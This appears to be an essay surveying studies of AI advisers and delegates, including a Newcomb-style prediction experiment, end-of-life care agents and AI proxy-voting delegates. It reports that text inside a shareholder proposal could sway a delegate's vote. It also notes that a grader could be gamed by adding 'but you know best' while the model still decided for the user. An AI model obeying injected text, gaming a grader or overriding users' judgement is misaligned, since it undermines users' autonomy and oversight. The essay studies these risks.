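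People can also think highly of an adviser and still do what they would have done without it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants make a donation decision with real consequences after discussing it with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic, but their donations did not differ between the three conditions. Many people have settled habits about giving to charity, so the chatbots may have had little room to influence them. Someone who has no idea whether to leave her job may be easier to sway.

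### Predictions that change the choice

An algorithm may influence people without giving any advice. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969. A participant can take both of two boxes or only Box B. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI system has predicted that she will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. The system makes its prediction before she chooses, so her choice cannot change what is in Box B.

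| Her choice | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Only B | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B contains. When participants heard that a random device had filled Box B, 15% to 26% of them took only that box. When they heard that an AI had predicted their choice, 41% to 45% did. Across the two studies, hearing about the AI's prediction raised the odds of giving up the certain dollar by a factor of 3.39. There was no real prediction, and the researchers had said nothing about how accurate the AI was.

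Some philosophers think it is rational to take only Box B, because doing so is evidence that the AI predicted it and that the $3 is there. On that reasoning, if the AI is right with probability a, the average payoffs are

only B = 3a

both boxes = 1 + 3(1 − a) = 4 − 3a

Taking only Box B is then better if a is more than 2/3. On average, participants thought the AI was right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, taking both boxes would pay an average of $2.14 and taking Box B alone $1.86, so even the philosophers' reasoning favours taking both. Some participants will have thought the AI was more accurate than that, but those who took one box and those who took two rated its accuracy similarly.

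In another test, people played five rounds and saw the results after each. For one group, the AI always predicted "both", so Box B was always empty. In the fifth round, 31% of them still took only Box B and got nothing. The rest had sensibly learned to take the certain dollar, which also made the AI look more accurate. Across this group and a second one, for whom the AI always predicted "only B", its accuracy rose from 51% to 59% although it never changed its predictions.

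The same thing could happen to Ines. Suppose her assistant predicts that she will never finish a music course, and she doesn't apply because she assumes it knows her. The prediction comes true, and anyone who checks the assistant's record will conclude it understands her well. A high accuracy score would then partly reflect its influence on her.

Naito and Shirado's title goes a little beyond their evidence, because they recorded what people chose, not which options they had considered. The effect isn't specific to AI either. In imagined situations such as a job interview, 11% of choices gave up the certain benefit when nobody had made a prediction, compared with 27% when an AI had and 37% when a human expert had. People have long deferred to fortune-tellers and to parents who know their child. The main difference with AI is that one system can make predictions about millions of people.

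### Right advice for the wrong reasons

Suppose a father who cares more about his family than his career is deciding whether to take a promotion or keep more time for his children. One adviser tells him to keep the time because his children need him. A second gives the same advice, but because it leaves him free for a bigger job later. A third tells him to take the promotion because the money will let him look after his family.

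In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people to choose among three kinds of adviser in eight everyday dilemmas. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure each person's values and work out which decision those values favoured. Participants chose the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision 40% of the time. They chose the one that shared their values and recommended the favoured decision 31% of the time, and the one that recommended the favoured decision for reasons they didn't share 29% of the time.

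People may have wanted to hear the best case for the other side, made in terms they cared about. An adviser who makes that case still leaves them to think the decision through, which Mill thought developed a person's judgement. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire and didn't ask what the person would do. If the inference was often wrong, some people who seemed to want a challenge were just choosing the adviser who agreed with them.

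The participants then considered new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment in public, giving money to charity or screening job applicants. They could use one of the advisers or refuse them all. They refused 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted and 38% of the time when it would act for them in the same situations. They refused 27% of the time when it would draft a message that they could edit first, although those situations were different. They did not clearly prefer any one kind of adviser to act for them. So sharing someone's values and reaching the decision they favoured was not enough for them to let an adviser act. People still let an adviser act 62% of the time, though they might have been less willing if the tasks had been real.

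A survey by Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), reported in *Position*, asked about reasons more directly. It had 150 Americans imagine three equally accurate AI systems. The first couldn't explain its decisions. The other two explained theirs truthfully, but the second's reasoning could feel foreign, while the third reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. Of the respondents, 86.6% said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the third. A statistically clear majority preferred it in 5 of 16 areas, including advice on moral dilemmas, sharing out scarce medical care, bail and military targeting. Having no preference was most common for weather forecasts and scheduling meetings.

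The descriptions weren't neutral, since few people would choose "foreign" over "thoughtful" and "informed". The results for particular areas are more useful than the 86.6% figure, because everyone read the same descriptions and still answered differently about bail than about the weather. These results fit Tasioulas's view that human decisions matter most in serious, disputed cases.

Participants also ranked versions of these systems for self-driving cars and for allocating kidneys. Their first choice was a system that reasoned like a person, was easy to understand and could be adjusted. Their second was the same system without the ability to adjust it, ahead of an adjustable system that did not reason like a person. This is a little worrying because a system that thinks like Ines may make the same mistakes she does, and she is least likely to notice those.

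### Agreeing with an agent but not letting it decide

The difference between agreeing with an algorithm and letting it decide was sharpest in workshops on end-of-life care. For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) ran these workshops with 15 people aged 41 to 68 who had been seriously ill or had seen someone close to them become seriously ill. Each participant told an AI agent what they valued in daily life, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing at the bedside. In each scenario, they decided whether they would want resuscitation, then read the agent's recommendation and reasons and said whether they agreed.

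Participants agreed with the agent's recommendation in 65 of the 75 cases, or 86.7%, which appears to be the figure NUS Medicine reports for its prototype. But in nine of those 65, the person had first chosen the opposite and then accepted the agent's recommendation. The agent matched the person's own choice in only 56 cases, or 75%. Participants had refused resuscitation in 43 cases, so an agent that always recommended against it would have matched their choices 57% of the time.

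The nine changes of mind are hard to interpret. The agent may have shown people what followed from their own values, which is what a good adviser does, or it may have talked them out of what they wanted. One woman said it gave her words for what she was feeling. Another felt it had been training her, when she was supposed to be training it. A man complained that it was too agreeable and never helped him analyze a scenario.

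Several participants who agreed with the agent still would not let it decide. One man agreed with it in four of the five scenarios, after changing his mind in two of them. But he called ending life support a very painful decision, "so the bot cannot make it". Another would trust only a doctor. A woman who trusted the agent because she had trained it still wanted another person to witness the process, which felt cold with just her and the bot.

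Others wanted the agent to have more power. One woman would rather have the agent decide than a doctor, who she believed would have to attempt resuscitation, or relatives "that want you to live no matter what". A widow wanted to spare her children the guilt of deciding, and another participant suggested that the agent could make the recommendation for them. Scanlon made a similar point, that people would rather some choices didn't reflect on them.

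Fifteen people imagining emergencies can't show how common these views are. But the man who agreed four times and still refused was consistent. He thought the agent's answers were right but that giving them was not its job, so making it more accurate would not answer his objection.

### Hall's two delegates

A person who lets a delegate decide needs to know whom it is working for. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, the political scientist Hall built an AI delegate to vote on shareholder proposals. With Claude's help, he wrote down his views on how companies should be run. He favours transparency, distrusts concentrated power and dislikes proposals that put ideology ahead of evidence. He then gave the delegate a contested proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, as he would have, and for the same reasons.

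That is a single vote, and Hall himself judged whether it was right. He tested a second delegate on 35 real proposals. He gave it instructions based on the principles of ISS, one of two firms that dominate the business of advising funds how to vote, and compared its recommendations with ISS's own. With the right instructions, they agreed on over 90% of the proposals. As with the stroke patients, nearly all of whom wanted the drug, it would help to know how many of the 35 were easy to decide. Still, this delegate could do much of the work of a professional adviser.

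The agreement depended on how Hall worded the instructions. It changed noticeably, for example, when they emphasised "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability". Hall also found that text in a proposal could change how a delegate voted.

### The power to write the instructions

JPMorgan presented Proxy IQ as a way to stop depending on outside advisers such as ISS. Hall points out that this only moves the ideology, because somebody still has to write down which principles the system will follow. Like whoever set the hospital's 80%, the person who writes a delegate's instructions decides many votes before anyone makes a proposal.

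A high agreement score doesn't remove this power. Suppose two sets of instructions each match ISS on 32 of 35 proposals, or 91%. If they differ from ISS on different proposals, they disagree with each other on six. A fund could choose either set and truthfully advertise over 90% agreement, and its choice would determine how it voted on those six. They would probably include the most contested proposals, since small differences in wording are likely to matter there.

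This power grows when a few delegates handle most of the votes. According to Hall, ISS and its rival Glass Lewis have more than 90% of the market for voting advice, and a recommendation from ISS may move a vote by 20 percentage points. Hall imagines three AI systems replacing them and handling 80% of the votes. A fund manager who edited one sentence could then change how millions of people's shares were voted on the same afternoon, and the owners would see only that their delegate had voted as usual.

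The obvious way to keep control is to write one's own instructions, as Hall did with Claude's help. But Ellis and Huang found that people describe their preferences badly and that an AI system can describe them better. If Ines has a model help her write down what she believes, it may add some of its own leanings to her instructions. She will probably still accept the result as her own, because it sounds better than what she would have written.

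Instructions that users never see can affect them as well. In the five-day experiment, one group's model was supposed to remember earlier conversations. On the first day it had none to remember and had only been told to personalise its answers, yet the group was less willing to take its advice than people whose model had no such instruction. Akbulut and colleagues think the instruction may explain the difference. In a pilot, they had also noticed the model making conversations more emotional, and had rewritten its instructions to stop this. They were careful and had an ethics board, but a company that profits when people come back every day could edit the same instructions to encourage them to return.

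### Which safeguards have been tested

Researchers have tested only a few ways of protecting people who hand over decisions. One is to give the delegate detailed principles. Hall found that a model given ISS's principles was much harder to sway than one without them, although he could still change its vote on one controversial proposal. Such principles make it harder for outsiders to influence the delegate, but they don't limit the influence of the person who writes them.

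Another precaution is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. Sim and colleagues did this so that participants would not trust the agent too much. The agent disagreed with them 19 times, and they switched to its answer nine times. The precaution may have helped, since nobody knows how often they would have followed the agent if they had seen its answer first. At the least, it left a record of what each person had originally wanted, which showed that the agent's 86.7% figure was partly a result of its influence on their decisions.

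Sharma and colleagues tested whether a common training method keeps an AI assistant from taking over users' judgement. Developers often use a *preference model*, a program that scores answers by how much people would like them, and train the assistant to get high scores. The researchers wrote 360 requests that invited Claude to take over someone's judgement and had it produce 32 answers to each. They then used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best one. The chosen answers took over the user's judgement about as often as answers chosen without the preference model, so ordinary training of this kind neither caused the problem nor fixed it.

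For comparison, the researchers also used a rule that, whenever possible, picked an answer that didn't take over the person's decision. Claude often produced such an answer among the 32, so the comparison shows how much better a preference model could do. But the rule relied on another AI system to grade the answers, and this grader was unreliable. Sometimes, when two answers gave identical advice, it passed only the one that added something like "but you know best". A model trained against such a grader might learn to add the phrase while still making the person's decision for them.

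The safeguard people ask for most often is a human with the final say. Several of Sim and colleagues' participants wanted one, and Hall advises treating an AI system as one adviser among several. He also suggests that a delegate should warn its owner when a small change of wording would reverse its recommendation. He has not tested these ideas, and a final say does little to protect someone who doesn't use it. Few people on Habermolt, for instance, revised what their agents had written. Hall concluded about his own delegate, "I'm not letting it vote unsupervised again anytime soon", but he had taken the time to find out how it could go wrong, which most owners won't do.
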